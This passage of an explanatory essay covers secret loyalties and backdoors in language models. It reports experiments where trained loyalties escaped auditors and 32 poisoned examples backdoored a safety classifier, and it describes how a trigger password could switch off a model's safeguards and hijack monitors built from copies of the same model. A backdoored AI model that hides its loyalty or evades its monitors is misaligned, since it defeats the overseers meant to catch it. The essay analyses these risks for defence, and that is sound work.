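Forethought suspects that leading companies were at Plan C in January 2026. If so, an attacker doesn't need to poison anything, because swapping in a different model is easier. Better learning algorithms would not help, so the money should go to access controls first. For research, Forethought suggests giving about 55% of additional effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan C gets so little because it is purely a security problem, which machine learning research can't fix.

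The note's guess that questioning a model would probably expose a secret loyalty today may be too optimistic. In a 2026 experiment cited in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into Qwen-2.5 models. Auditors with realistic access could not tell these models from normal ones, and asking directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. A position paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, is more hopeful about audits because a loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, so auditors can list likely beneficiaries and test for each.

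The cost calculation can't determine how much to spend on preventing hidden loyalties. If a hidden loyalty would do $10 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, a defence that prevents it is worth up to $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the defence is worth up to $100,000 a year. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities. Neither figure is relevant to a shop with a customer-service chatbot. But it seems reasonable for a company that trains models for governments to pay for the cheaper measures on the list without waiting for a better estimate, especially since access controls and data records also protect against ordinary theft and mistakes.

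### Defences that undo each other

Using several defences together doesn't guarantee the benefit of all of them. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025) reviewed how defences interact. They found that defences conflict mainly when a later one removes something an earlier one relies on or overwrites the earlier one's changes.

Some defences interfere with each other. For example, some developers watermark a model by planting a harmless backdoor in it, so that they can later prove a stolen copy is theirs. Adversarial training weakens backdoors, so a developer who adds it afterwards may lose the watermark. Other pairs work well together, such as differential privacy and defences against poisoning.

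Under a simple rule, two defences are compatible if they act at different stages, for example one on the data before training and the other during training. Duddu and colleagues tested this rule on 30 combinations that nobody had studied before, and it scored 36% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Their own method, which also checks for the two kinds of conflict, scored 86%. They ran these tests on classifiers, so the scores may not carry over to language models.

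Their list also leaves out permissions, logs and most other operational defences. These don't change θ, so they seem less likely to cause conflicts, but they still can. For example, Anthropic's classifiers seem to have made Fable 5.1 easier to hijack, and testing the classifiers and the model separately would not have shown this.

### Why failure rates don't multiply

Even compatible defences can fail together. Suppose 5% of attacks are good enough to get past every layer, and each layer stops 95% of the rest. Tested alone, each layer misses 9.75% of attacks. Multiplying the rates for three layers gives

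0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.09%

but slightly more than 5% of attacks actually get through, about 54 times as many. Multiplication is correct only if getting past one layer makes an attack no more likely to get past the next. The correct calculation uses the second layer's failure rate *on attacks that have already beaten the first*, and the third layer's rate on attacks that have beaten both. Developers rarely publish those figures. An adaptive attacker makes the error worse by sending only the attacks that work.

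Layers built from the same model are especially likely to fail together. Forethought describes a password that switches off a model's safeguards. If copies of that model also monitor it, the password could also hijack the monitors that should report the attack. Separate monitors can have backdoors of their own. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. The classifier lost so little robustness that ordinary attack tests could miss the backdoor.

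Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This would help more against a corrupt insider at one company than against poisoned data on the public web, since all the developers probably collect much of the same data. Because models can share weaknesses in this way, a permission check in ordinary code is usually a better second layer than another language model.

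### What EU law requires

Some companies have less freedom to decide that an attack is too unlikely to matter. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. These systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err and poisoning of the training data or pretrained components. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and providers may use integrated defences, operational ones or both.

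As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into products already covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider should check the amended text before relying on the original timetable. Under separate rules that took effect on 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing and adequately protect both the model and the infrastructure it runs on. These duties cover part of what Banerjee and Aarne recommend.
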